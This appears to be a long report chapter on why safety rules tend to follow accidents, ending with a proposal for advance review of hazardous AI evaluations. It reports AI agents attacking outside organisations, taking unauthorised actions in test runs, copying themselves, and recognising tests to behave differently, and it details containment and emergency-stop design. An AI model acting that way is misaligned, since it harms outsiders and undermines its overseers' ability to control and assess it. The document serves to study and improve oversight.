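About 120 of the 200 laboratories therefore have no accidents in the whole decade. By the rule of three, this shows only that their accident rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, a limit six times the true rate, but the staff are more likely to conclude that they are careful. Only someone who counts accidents across all the laboratories, as Sulkin and Pike did with infections, can see that there are ten a year.

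Drug companies have to be more careful with clean records than laboratories do. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, when a side effect does not appear in a drug's trials, regulators expect the company to use the rule of three to set an upper limit on its frequency. The article notes that this limit can make a side effect look more common than it is. Still, a similar practice in laboratories would replace "we have never had an accident" with an upper limit on the accident rate, which others could challenge.

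### Twenty quiet years and one accident

An accident provides much more information than a quiet year. Suppose a safety officer thinks that a new procedure is almost certainly safe, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year. The officer also allows a 1 percent chance that it is dangerous, with a 1 in 50 chance of an accident each year. The overall estimate is

(0.99 × 0.0001) + (0.01 × 0.02) ≈ 0.0003

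or 0.03 percent a year.

Twenty years then pass without an accident. A safe procedure would produce that record with probability 0.9999^20, or 0.998, and a dangerous one with probability 0.98^20, or 0.668. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, multiplies each starting belief by the probability it gave to what happened, then divides by the total:

P(dangerous) = (0.01 × 0.668) / (0.01 × 0.668 + 0.99 × 0.998) ≈ 0.0067

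The officer's estimate of the yearly risk falls to about 0.023 percent. In the twenty-first year there is an accident, which a dangerous procedure was 200 times as likely to cause:

P(dangerous) = (0.0067 × 0.02) / (0.0067 × 0.02 + 0.9933 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.57

The estimate rises to about 1.2 percent a year, roughly fifty times its value before the accident. Twenty years without an accident had lowered it by only about a fifth. It would take more than 240 further accident-free years to bring the probability that the procedure is dangerous back down to 1 percent.

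Someone who tightens a rule only after an accident can therefore be reasoning well. But the estimate depends heavily on the starting belief. If the officer had begun with a 1 in 10,000 chance that the procedure was dangerous, the same history would have led to an estimate of only 0.036 percent, and the officer might have seen no need for a new rule. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that even starting beliefs chosen to be neutral can lead to conflicting advice.

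Bayes' rule also applies only to possibilities that somebody has listed. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues point out in *Reverse Bayesianism* that Bayesian theory does not describe how people react to events they had not foreseen. A safety officer at Marburg could not have assigned a probability to a virus that nobody had imagined.

Few people do this arithmetic. Kousky, Pratt and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Virgin Versus Experienced Risks*, suggest that people overreact to the first accident of a kind they had never considered, and underreact to another accident of a familiar kind. They guess that people might raise an estimate from 0.01 percent to 5 percent when the evidence justified raising it only to 1 percent.

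Their main evidence is property prices around St. Louis after the great flood of 1993. Prices fell by 2 to 5 percent on average in areas expected to flood about once in 500 years, whether or not the property had flooded. They hardly changed in areas expected to flood about once in 100 years, although many of those areas had flooded. Kousky and colleagues argue that owners in the 100-year areas should have revised their beliefs too, because the local records were too short to measure such a rare risk and this flood was worse than any before it. Psychology may not fully explain the difference. Owners with mortgages in the 100-year areas had to buy flood insurance, so buyers there already had to consider flooding when deciding what a house was worth.

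Laboratory infections fit this idea fairly well. Microbiologists had been catching typhoid and brucellosis for decades, and another case changed little. But the unfamiliar fever at Marburg led the CDC to open a new kind of laboratory within about two years.

Ignorance does not explain mouth pipetting, however, or the missing lab coats at UCLA, because people knew about the danger in both cases.

### Warnings that reassured people

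A warning can make people less careful if nothing bad follows it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested this on students and on NASA employees and contractors. In their first study, participants rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or avoided failure only by luck. They rated the lucky managers similarly to the successful ones, and the failed managers significantly differently from both.

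In a second set of studies, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If that is right, telling people the correct probability may not be enough to make them careful. These experiments are also better evidence than most accident histories, because the researchers controlled the outcome instead of starting from a disaster and searching backwards for warnings.

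In a near miss, one barrier has usually failed, and either another barrier held or somebody was lucky. According to research summarised in AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, an article for industrial hygienists, people who hear that good precautions prevented an accident take substantially fewer precautions afterwards, while people who hear that only luck prevented it are about as careful as those who heard nothing. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, were more hopeful that some near misses could make people more cautious.

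After the 30-gram mistake at Texas Tech, a student could have concluded that the laboratory handled mistakes well or that everyone in the building had been lucky. The professor's quick response may have made the first conclusion easier to believe.

Tinsley attributes organisations' failure to learn from near misses partly to dysfunctional leadership and partly to more basic psychology. Leaders seem to have some influence. A study of NASA's unmanned missions, described in Design World, used records of in-flight problems from 1989 to 2010. NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders stressed safety over other goals such as efficiency, and also when they stressed the project's importance. SLAC's experience suggests that stressing a project's importance can backfire, because emphasis on the scientific mission there added to the pressure to cut corners.

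Another remedy is to define a near miss by how much the danger rose, regardless of the outcome. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does something like this. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* says the nuclear industry calls an event a near miss when a fault or mistake has raised the risk of damage to a reactor core enough for the commission to send an inspection team. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's security alarm of 27 June would have led to an inspection even though nobody yet knew of any harm.

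For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into British accidents, including the collapse of a colliery waste tip at Aberfan in 1966, which killed 144 people, most of them schoolchildren. He found that disasters usually have an "incubation period", often years long, in which events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard pile up, but only the disaster makes everyone revise those beliefs. During this period, some people have part of the information but do not pass it on. Others concentrate on a different, more visible problem, or dismiss complaints because they come from outsiders.

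The smallpox laboratory at Birmingham matches this description closely. The inspector knew that the building lacked an airlock, WHO had reservations about it, and the doctoral student knew how people actually worked, but nobody combined these pieces of information.

Turner began with disasters, so he could not show how often similar warnings accumulate in organisations that never have one. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the American sociologist Diane Vaughan, has the same limitation but traces one organisation's decisions in much greater detail. The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals that hot gas was never supposed to reach. After an early flight, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They analysed the damage, judged that the seal still had a safety margin, and approved the next flight. More seals were damaged on later flights, and each safe return made the damage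 seem more normal. On the cold morning of 28 January 1986, the seals failed and all seven of Challenger's crew died.

Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". She found that the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. By the time of the launch, they had followed their own procedures and classified the damage as an acceptable risk. Working without lab coats became normal at UCLA in a similar way, although it broke the rules.

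The near misses of 2014 don't fit this explanation, because they alarmed the White House enough to pause funding. The existing dispute over enhanced viruses had probably made people more likely to see the lapses as lucky escapes.

### Who bears the cost of an accident

An experimenter who stops to add a precaution loses time immediately. If the precaution prevents an accident, much of the benefit may go to other people. Chelius, in *The Control of Industrial Accidents*, notes that the costs and benefits of risky work often fall on different decision-makers. He also describes a test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed for negligence. A person should take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

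B < PL

Suppose a precaution costs a laboratory $5,000 and would eliminate a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident costing $20 million. The expected loss from the accident is $20,000, so the precaution is worth taking. But if the laboratory would pay only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $2,000, and skipping the precaution saves it money on average.

Chelius explains that in an ideal market the injured worker would not end up paying for the injury. Workers who understood the danger would demand higher wages, and the employer would then install any precaution cheaper than the extra pay. This works only if workers know the risk and can bargain over it. Janet Parker worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory, and nothing suggests that anyone offered her extra pay for the risk. Hugging Face did not know about OpenAI's tests, so it could not demand a fee for the risk they posed.

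Making experimenters liable for damage would correct some of this without requiring a regulator to predict each hazard. But liability works badly for the largest harms, because a laboratory that causes an epidemic can't pay for the damage, and no one would survive to sue if a collider experiment destroyed the Earth.

The accidents that injured the experimenters are harder to explain this way. Louis Slotin, who stood beside the plutonium, and the Texas Tech student, who held the pestle, both had strong personal reasons to be careful. Paul Berg, by contrast, gave up an experiment that could have advanced his career because it might have harmed strangers. People may also overestimate the burden of precautions, since Galasso and colleagues found that stricter rules had little detectable effect on how much California's chemists published.

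Elections can also give politicians more reason to pay for relief after a disaster than for preparedness before it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared presidential votes in American counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters. The president's party gained votes when relief spending rose, but spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points, and each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief.

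Preparedness was a very good investment all the same. Healy and Malhotra estimate that raising it by 1 percent, or $6.7 million, prevented $49.4 million of damage in the next election cycle:

49.4 / 6.7 ≈ 7.4

Each dollar spent on preparedness therefore saved about $7 within one cycle and about $15 over the life of the investment, allowing for interest and the gradual wear of things like flood defences. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The estimate is an average for past projects, so the next dollar might save less, but even a much smaller saving could exceed the cost.

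This evidence only partly applies to safety rules. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, but not collective relief, such as grants to clear debris. A safety rule pays nobody directly, whether it comes before or after an accident. The study therefore helps explain why politicians neglect prevention, but not why they pass rules after an accident.

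Gasper and Reeves (2011) provide a possible reason. They examined elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but reacted far more strongly to what officials did about it. A new rule after an accident is a visible response, even though it doesn't give anyone money.

### Events that get attention

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the best-known theory of why some accidents change policy. He calls these accidents "focusing events". They are sudden and fairly rare, and the public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time. They do harm, or show that greater harm is possible, and the harm is concentrated in one place or group. They give people who already wanted a change a reason to demand one, and make the issue hard for opponents to ignore.

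Birkland's definition helps to explain why thousands of laboratory infections had less effect on rules than a few cases outside laboratories. Pike's total works out at about 85 infections a year, scattered among laboratories that often kept them quiet, so people never learned of the problem all at once, as they did with the London smallpox escape.

Birkland himself explored the theory's limits. He compared earthquakes with hurricanes and found that earthquakes had a much better organised group of scientists and engineers pressing for precautions. A disaster without such a group may produce sympathy and relief money but no new policy. The Exxon Valdez accident helped end a long deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation, but Kahn's study of House votes suggests that attention does not guarantee support.

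The reasoning can also be circular. If a historian calls an accident a focusing event because a new rule followed it, the theory cannot be proved wrong. A fair test would have to choose the events before looking at what followed. Hazards can also attract attention without an accident, as the newspaper stories about black holes at Brookhaven showed.

### Who could have stopped the experiment

Attention helps only if someone can act on it. In many of these cases, the person who could stop an experiment was the one who wanted to do it, or that person's employer. Henry Bedson was the safety officer for his own smallpox laboratory. Wilson could complain about hand stacking, but the laboratory made the decision. OpenAI decided when its own hacking tests could restart.

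Texas Tech offers an unusually good comparison because it had a review committee for recombinant DNA but none for explosives, though it was equally capable of setting up either. The difference was that NIH had made review a condition of its funding and the Department of Homeland Security had not.

The authority to refuse an experiment is also not enough if the experiment can begin without anyone requesting approval. In 2004, nobody asked SLAC's managers for permission to do the live electrical work, which they would have refused.

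### What the early cases had in common

Recombinant DNA and the collider reviews are the clearest cases in which scientists examined a new hazard before it had hurt anyone. In both, a respected insider publicly described a specific disaster that would have harmed outsiders. Berg's group named the experiments it feared, and Frank Wilczek named strangelets, though he was trying to reassure people. Both cases also had a natural time to ask questions, before anyone had made the most worrying hybrids in the first and before a new machine started up in the second.

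Both fields also found other evidence to use in place of the missing accidents. Physicists counted collisions between cosmic rays and the Moon. Biologists knew about infections in ordinary laboratories, and reused precautions from work on tumour viruses. Kousky and colleagues think people have difficulty extrapolating from one risk to a similar one, so both fields deserve some credit for doing so. But their use of related risks also makes the early rules look less independent of accidents. Much of DOE's system of accelerator rules likewise came from nuclear reactors. A rule that appears early in one field may have been borrowed from another field where it came late.

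Acting early required little sacrifice in both cases. Governments and public funding bodies also paid for most of the work, so they could intervene without first passing a law.

The differences matter more to anyone who wants to copy these examples. Biologists asked for a review, stopped some experiments while they waited, and accepted rules that changed their daily work. Brookhaven ordered its review only after a newspaper story. NIH could withhold grants, but the collider panels could only advise.

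Biologists could also learn in stages, by weakening bacteria and testing whether they survived. Physicists could not test the end of the world on a small scale, so they had to rely much more on argument. Recombinant DNA is also the better example of prospective review, because a committee could refuse to approve an experiment.

Authority separates the cases where rules came early from those where they came late better than the other explanations do. People knew less about recombinant DNA in 1975 than about laboratory fires in 2008, and molecular biologists were at least as eager to publish as chemists, but the biologists had a funder that was willing to set conditions. This judgement rests on a small number of famous cases, and the cases where rules came early concerned hazards that proved to be minor or probably did not exist. The same arrangement might not have worked if caution had delayed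 a field by ten years.

### The case for waiting

Some late rules are better than the ones people would have written earlier, because an accident shows which barrier failed. Without the dropped dish at Detrick, few people would have guessed that spraying disinfectant could make a spill worse. People feared that the LHC might destroy the Earth, but the accident that happened was a bad electrical joint wrecking part of the collider. The recombinant DNA rules came early, and they pushed scientists at UCSF towards a less safe plasmid.

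A mistaken rule also uses up money and patience. *Health and Safety Regulation* (Viscusi, DeMuth and Burnley, 1994) describes the disappointment that followed a wave of American safety laws in the 1970s. A leading author of the law that created OSHA had predicted that it would cut workplace injuries by about half. OSHA issued thousands of standards, but its inspectors visited a firm at a rate of about once every 75 years. Many standards specified equipment in detail. A standard for how well a machine guard had to work could have covered more types of machine at lower cost.

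The chapter also argues that regulators should use the average expected harm rather than the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval, and should allow for people's dislike of risk when they decide how bad that harm would be. The choice matters when no accident has happened yet. After 300 runs without an accident, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 percent on the accident rate. A statistician who started by treating every accident rate as equally likely would expect a rate of 1/302, or about 0.33 percent, so a regulator who used the upper limit as the estimate would overstate the expected harm about threefold.

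However, factories had been injuring people for a century before OSHA existed, so regulators had plenty of experience when they wrote the poor rules that Viscusi and colleagues describe. Waiting provides information, but people may not use it well. After Sheharbano Sangji's death, many universities reviewed chemicals that catch fire in air but missed explosives like those at Texas Tech.

The argument for waiting is also stronger against detailed rules than against prospective review. Nobody in 1960 could have written a rule about the exact virus that later infected workers in Marburg, but someone could have asked, before the workers cut up wild monkeys, what would happen if the animals carried an unknown disease. A reviewer who doesn't know the answer can choose a precaution that protects against many possible hazards, as remote control did at Los Alamos. Review can still waste time or cause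 false confidence, so it needs to be quick and easy to revise.

Waiting for an accident before making rules is hardest to defend when a single error could harm very many people, as Morone and Woodhouse said of trial and error in general. In the worked example above, it took an accident to show that the procedure was dangerous, and the arithmetic would be the same whether that accident killed one person or a million.

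The table compares the main cases. "Early" means before the feared harm had happened in that field.

| Case | Warning beforehand | What prompted the rule or review | Who could stop the work at the time | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory infections, United States | Advice against mouth pipetting from 1915 | Decades of infections | Usually the laboratory's own managers | Late |
| Marburg virus, 1967 | None; nobody knew of the virus | 31 infections and seven deaths | Unclear | Late |
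| Smallpox at Birmingham, 1978 | The 1966 outbreak; missing barriers that the inspector reported | The 1973 London escape led to national review, and Parker's death to calls for compulsory notification | The university; the national panel only advised | Review came first but failed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Scientists' fear of spreading tumour genes | The scientists' own request | NIH, through grants, and local committees from 1976 | Early |
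| Enhanced pathogens, from 2011 | Fear of a laboratory-made pandemic | Alarm over the ferret experiments, then the near misses of 2014 | Funding agencies | After the first experiments, before any confirmed outbreak from one |
| Chemical plants | Engineers had used hazard analysis since the 1960s | Flixborough, Bhopal and Pasadena | Mainly the company | Late |
| University chemistry | Missing lab coats at UCLA; the 30-gram mistake at Texas Tech | One death and one explosion | Professors and university managers | Late |
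| Plutonium experiments at Los Alamos | Wilson's complaint | Two deaths | The laboratory's leaders | Late |
| DOE accelerators, 1992 order | Experience with nuclear reactors | Wider tightening of DOE safety rules | DOE and the laboratory | Mostly borrowed from reactors |
| Electrical work at SLAC, 2004 | Faulty permits found in July | Simon's burns led to stricter enforcement | Managers, but nobody asked them | Rules came first, but people ignored them |
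| Helium at the LHC, 2008 | Studies of helium leaks from 1999 | CERN closed the tunnel in advance and added stricter limits after the leak | CERN | Early for people, late for the machine |
| Collider disaster reviews, 1999–2008 | Speculation about strangelets and black holes | Publicity, or the expectation of it | Laboratory directors and, for the LHC, probably the CERN Council | Early, though older colliders had already run |
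| AI hacking tests, 2026 | Agents' earlier misbehaviour and security alarms | Attacks on outside people and systems | The developers and evaluators themselves | Late and still incomplete |

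## Whether AI testers can review a hazard before its first accident

It is too late to review tests of hacking ability before their first accident. But evaluators also run other hazardous tests that have caused no publicly known serious harm. Some measure whether AI helps people do laboratory biology, and some whether models can copy themselves. Others study models that researchers have trained to misbehave, or put many agents together to see how they interact. Some accidents may have gone unnoticed, since neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached about its models' break-ins had noticed them. As far as anyone knows, though, there is still time to review these tests before their first accident.

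### Trials of help with biology

An uplift trial measures how much AI improves people's ability to do something dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by that of people with ordinary tools such as web search, so a ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions at biosafety level 2 on tasks that resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core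 tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a ratio of success rates of 0.79. Too few people succeeded to rule out a modest benefit from AI, and a later analysis of all the tasks together estimated the ratio at about 1.4.

An ethics board approved this trial in advance, and the researchers thank an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) for its help. They chose materials that beginners could handle safely: human cells that had tested negative for pathogens, the weakened K-12 strain of *E. coli*, and a virus that does not cause disease.

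Ethics boards and institutional biosafety committees don't normally judge the hazard that makes these trials worth doing. An ethics board protects the participants, and under US federal rules it should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A biosafety committee reviews the organisms, the genes and the laboratory. So neither has to consider whether to give 77 people eight weeks of practice with unfiltered models, or what a participant might later do with that experience.

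Hong and colleagues set up an advisory board that filled part of this gap. Its experts in biosecurity, virology and national security commented on the design and assessed the risks of publishing. Two of its ten members represented funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The board also authorised publication, but only after the participants had finished, much as in the 2011 review of the ferret papers.

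An IBC has nothing to review when a trial runs entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The computer tasks showed much more uplift than the laboratory tasks, but a rule that requires review only when microbes are used would cover only the laboratory tasks.

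Written answers can be hazardous too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection describes how the company asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, but a reviewer might still ask who keeps them. The company is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

AI can also do some of the laboratory work. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI model wrote the code for a robot that mixes liquids, and the robot assembled DNA correctly in all three experiments. The DNA came from a commercial kit, so the hazard was very small. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) approves such work for particular DNA in a particular organism. If a future agent also chose the DNA, the committee would have to approve limits on the agent's choices instead.

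AI conferences do not ensure that hazards are reviewed before an experiment. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reproduces the ethics approval question from the checklist of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The question concerns risks to study participants, so researchers who test an agent without human subjects can answer "not applicable" even if the agent could reach a stranger's server. Researchers also fill in the checklist after the experiment.

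### Copies, misbehaving models and groups of agents

Models have become much better at the steps involved in copying themselves. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites AISI figures that put this ability at 5 percent in 2023 and 60 percent in 2025. AISI had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously.

Other researchers give agents a reason to copy themselves. In one test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an automated process keeps shutting down services that the agent is supposed to maintain. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) put 21 agents in realistic working conditions without directly telling them to replicate, and found that the risk was widespread but depended heavily on the situation. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that an agent won't copy itself just because nobody told it to. Copying also makes an agent's escape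 more like the escape of a microbe than an explosion, because stopping the original does not stop its copies.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a self-spreading AI program on an isolated network. They left out features that would have helped it hide, asked university officials to help protect the equipment, and sought advice before publishing. They report that "new institutional processes had to be designed for research of this nature". They recommend that independent experts review the containment separately from the science, with minimum requirements for isolation, monitoring and an emergency stop.

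Models trained to misbehave also have no obvious review body. Anthropic's model that learned from 80 flawed exercises attacked other organisations only in simulation. A reviewer would want to know who can copy such a model, what tools it can use and when the researchers will delete it, and none of these questions concerns human subjects or microbes.

An accident involving cooperation among many agents has already partly happened. The attack on Hugging Face showed what agents can do when they cooperate, although it was not a planned test of cooperation, since the agents were supposed to work alone. Testing agents one at a time reveals little about how they cooperate, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 1,200 form 719,400.

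### An imagined review of 1,000 runs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model will copy itself when it learns that its server is about to shut down. The plan is to run each of 50 tasks 20 times. Twenty agents will work at a time, each for up to six hours, so the test will take about 12 days. The model's safety filters will be off. Each agent will have four virtual machines, internet access and a password for a commercial cloud account, and all the agents will install software through one shared service.

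Two reviewers, a security engineer and someone who has run similar tests, examine the plan and can refuse it. Neither works for the team proposing the test.

**What could the test affect outside the experiment?** With internet access, an agent could reach almost anyone. With the cloud password, it could rent a real server and leave a copy running there. Agents could also leave one another messages through the shared software service. The reviewers ask whether the experiment needs any of this. It doesn't, because an agent can show that it copies itself using only its own four machines. The evaluator replaces the internet with a fixed set of software and the cloud account with an imitation, and gives each agent its own copy of the software service.

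The reviewers insist on this because even rare unauthorised action becomes likely over 1,000 runs. If agents with internet access took unauthorised action at the rate AISI saw (10 of 122 runs), they would do so in about 82 of the 1,000 runs. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one such run. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require a rate of about one in 100,000, which nobody could demonstrate for a new model.

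Checking the connection is much easier, because all the runs depend on the same one. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that someone has left it open by mistake. Over 1,000 runs, an open connection would probably lead to harm, so the whole test has up to a 1 percent chance of harming an outsider this way. If the engineer checks by trying to reach the internet from a test machine, and this catches nine open connections in ten, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. Lu (2026) makes the general point in *Safe AI Evaluation* that checking a specific safety condition can be easier than solving the agent's task.

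**What if a task is impossible?** The engineer runs a prepared solution to each of the 50 tasks and finds that three solutions fail. Those three tasks would have left agents stuck in 60 runs. The evaluator repairs two of the tasks and drops the third, leaving 980 runs. An agent may also report that it is stuck, which ends its run without counting as a failure. AISI promised similar checks that its tasks have solutions. If the test were meant to show how agents behave when stuck, the reviewers could allow impossible tasks but require someone to watch each run.

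The plan names only the lead researcher, who wants the results, as able to stop the experiment. The reviewers add a duty officer from outside the team and an automatic stop if any message gets out. The researcher cannot overrule either. If each agent acts every ten seconds, twenty agents take 120 actions in one minute and 18,000 in two and a half hours, the time OpenAI took to stop a job in September.

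Stopping the agents may not stop everything they have started. Lu's example is a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The evaluator must therefore be able to cancel scheduled work, revoke passwords and check that nothing is still running. Before using the AI model, staff rehearse with a simple script that copies itself across the four machines, and confirm that the emergency stop removes every copy.

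The reviewers must see the plan again if the evaluator changes the model, adds a tool or a connection, lengthens the runs, or runs more than twenty agents at once, but not if the evaluator only corrects a spelling mistake in a task. An alert that an agent has left its machines also suspends the approval.

A new model needs another review even if nothing else changes. Participants in the 2025 biology trial received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, when those models came out. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found that the mid-2025 models had frequently given participants incorrect advice, while a 2026 model recommended the right DNA fragments and method. A reviewer whose conclusion relied on the earlier models' mistakes would have to reconsider it.

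The reviewers approve the 980 runs for this one model, without internet access, for 60 days. The first 20 runs must take place one at a time, with a person watching. The written decision also lists what nobody checked, such as unknown faults in the software that separates the virtual machines. Two people have each spent two days on the review.

### Why pilot runs cannot prove a test safe

The first 20 runs can show whether the alarms and the emergency stop work, but they show much less about how often the model will do something rare. By the rule of three, 20 runs without the rare behavior only rule out rates above roughly 15 percent.

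A short pilot can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. At AISI's rate, the chance of at least one run with unauthorised action in ten is

1 − (1 − 10/122)^10 ≈ 0.57

or about 57 percent. A long test can still miss rarer behaviour. Something that happens once in 1,000 runs appears at least once in 122 runs with probability

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^122 ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percent.

Both calculations assume that the runs are independent and that every run has the same rate. AISI's runs met neither condition. For ten runs, the same formula gives about 90 percent at Claude Mythos 5's rate and about 25 percent at GPT-5.6 Sol's. The 57 percent figure is an illustration, not a forecast for any particular model.

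A pilot needs about 300 runs without an event to rule out a rate of 1 percent. If the true rate is 1 percent, those runs will cause three events on average, with a 95 percent chance of at least one. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance of an event during the pilot is still 26 percent. A pilot without events would not be very reassuring either, because the rate could still be just under 1 percent, which would mean nearly ten events in the 980 runs.

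Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they could learn whether a hybrid was dangerous only by making it, so they weakened the bacteria first. An evaluator can take a comparable precaution by testing a model in a simulation of the outside world. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects without permission in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The tests put no real projects at risk, and the result is a good reason to keep that model away from real projects.

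A clean result in simulation is weaker evidence, because an agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. AISI reported in April that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a member of staff. An agent can also mistake a real setting for a test, as Mythos 5 did when it concluded that the real internet was a simulation.

Biology trials use harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show that performance on a stand-in predicts performance on similar tasks. They suggest, as an example, that the stand-in should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on those tasks. That threshold may be enough for comparing models, but it could leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained, which is a lot if the aim is to rule out a catastrophe.

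Evaluators can also cause fewer events by stopping at the first one. If events occur in 1 percent of runs, an evaluator who does this will stop after about 100 runs on average and cause one event, instead of about ten in 1,000 runs. This is sensible when the first event is likely to be small. But stopping can't prevent the first event, so a test that could do irreversible damage the first time needs barriers that hold even if the model behaves as badly as it can.

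### Objections to review

Irregular usually delivers AI test results in two or three days, so a two-day review could nearly double the wait. But accidents also cause delays. AISI found its incident on 28 July and announced on 1 October, 65 days later, that it could resume most of its tests. If review added two days to each test, it would make up for that time by preventing one such interruption in every 32 tests. Nobody knows whether review would prevent that many, though checking for an open connection takes minutes.

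There are too many runs to review each one. Anthropic searched 141,006 of them after the incidents. But reviewers would examine plans, and one plan can cover many runs. If each plan covered 1,000 runs, there would be about 141 reviews. At four days' work each, they would take two or three people a year. Tests that only ask a model written questions could usually skip review, unless the answers themselves might be dangerous.

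Secrecy is a harder problem. A developer may not want outsiders to know about an unreleased model, and a detailed plan for a biology test could help someone misuse it. Reviewers mostly need to know what the agent can reach and who can stop it, not how the company built the model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose storing plans where only authorised people can read them. This still means trusting more people with sensitive information, but secrecy at Camp Detrick kept safety lessons from civilian laboratories for years.

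Outside evaluators depend on developers for access to models, and often for their income. An evaluator that insists on a careful review may lose the work to one that doesn't. If every evaluator had to get approval, none could win business by skipping it, but a developer could still cut off an evaluator whose findings it disliked. Even METR, which took no payment from OpenAI, admitted that concern about future cooperation affected its drafting.

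The expense would also be harder on a small evaluator. If four days of reviewers' time costs $4,000, that adds 20 percent to a $20,000 test but only 0.2 percent to a $2 million one. Lu suggests that organisations share test environments that experts have already checked, so that reviewers can concentrate on what is different each time. Guan and colleagues plan to release their test environment publicly. But an undiscovered fault in a shared environment could affect everybody who uses it.

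The most serious objection to reviewing hazards in advance is that it may give false reassurance. Reviewers may approve a plan because they respect the person behind it, as happened at Birmingham, and staff may then watch the test less closely. Lu warns that a successful check confirms only the conditions somebody checked. Listing the unchecked hazards in the decision and giving the approval an expiry date would help people remember this, but neither would make up for a careless review.

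Finally, review could delay research that makes AI safer. Evaluators run these tests to find dangerous abilities before the public gets a model, and Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing such an ability is worse than raising a false alarm. If a developer waits for the results, a two-day review delays the release by two days and the public is no less safe. If the developer releases the model on a fixed date, the same delay could prevent proper testing. Reviewers would then need a faster procedure for urgent tests, with tighter containment because they would have less time to examine the plan.

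### Local committees, a shared panel or a regulator

Each testing organisation could set up its own committee, several could share a panel, or a government could create a regulator.

| | Local committee | Shared panel | Public regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the test systems | Usually good | Depends on what the evaluator submits | Depends on its staff and legal powers |
| Likely speed | Days | Days to weeks | Weeks or longer, unless it has a fast procedure |
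| Independence | From the experimenter, but not the employer | From both, if members step aside from their own organisations' tests | From both, unless the government runs the test |
| Near misses it sees | Its own organisation's | Those of all members | Everyone's, if reporting is compulsory |
| Source of its power to refuse | The employer | An agreement, or a condition of funding or model access | Law |

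Local committees would be the easiest to start, and they could follow the membership rules for institutional biosafety committees (IBCs). But NIH can withhold grants from an institution that ignores its IBC, while a committee at an AI company would have to rely on the company's promise to accept a refusal. An evaluation organization with five staff might also have too few uninvolved people to form a committee.

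A shared panel would suit small evaluators better. It would also see problems across many organisations, as Sulkin and Pike did with infections, and could warn one evaluator about a fault another had found. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI institutes review the methods of uplift studies before researchers collect any data. Such a panel could examine hazards at the same time, if it could refuse a study as well as criticise its statistics.

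The institutes run hazardous tests themselves, so they should not approve their own tests, but they could review one another's. AISI has already agreed to work with its Australian counterpart on good testing practice, and after its July incident it planned an independent review by METR. The same reviewers could examine the plan for the next test before the test starts.

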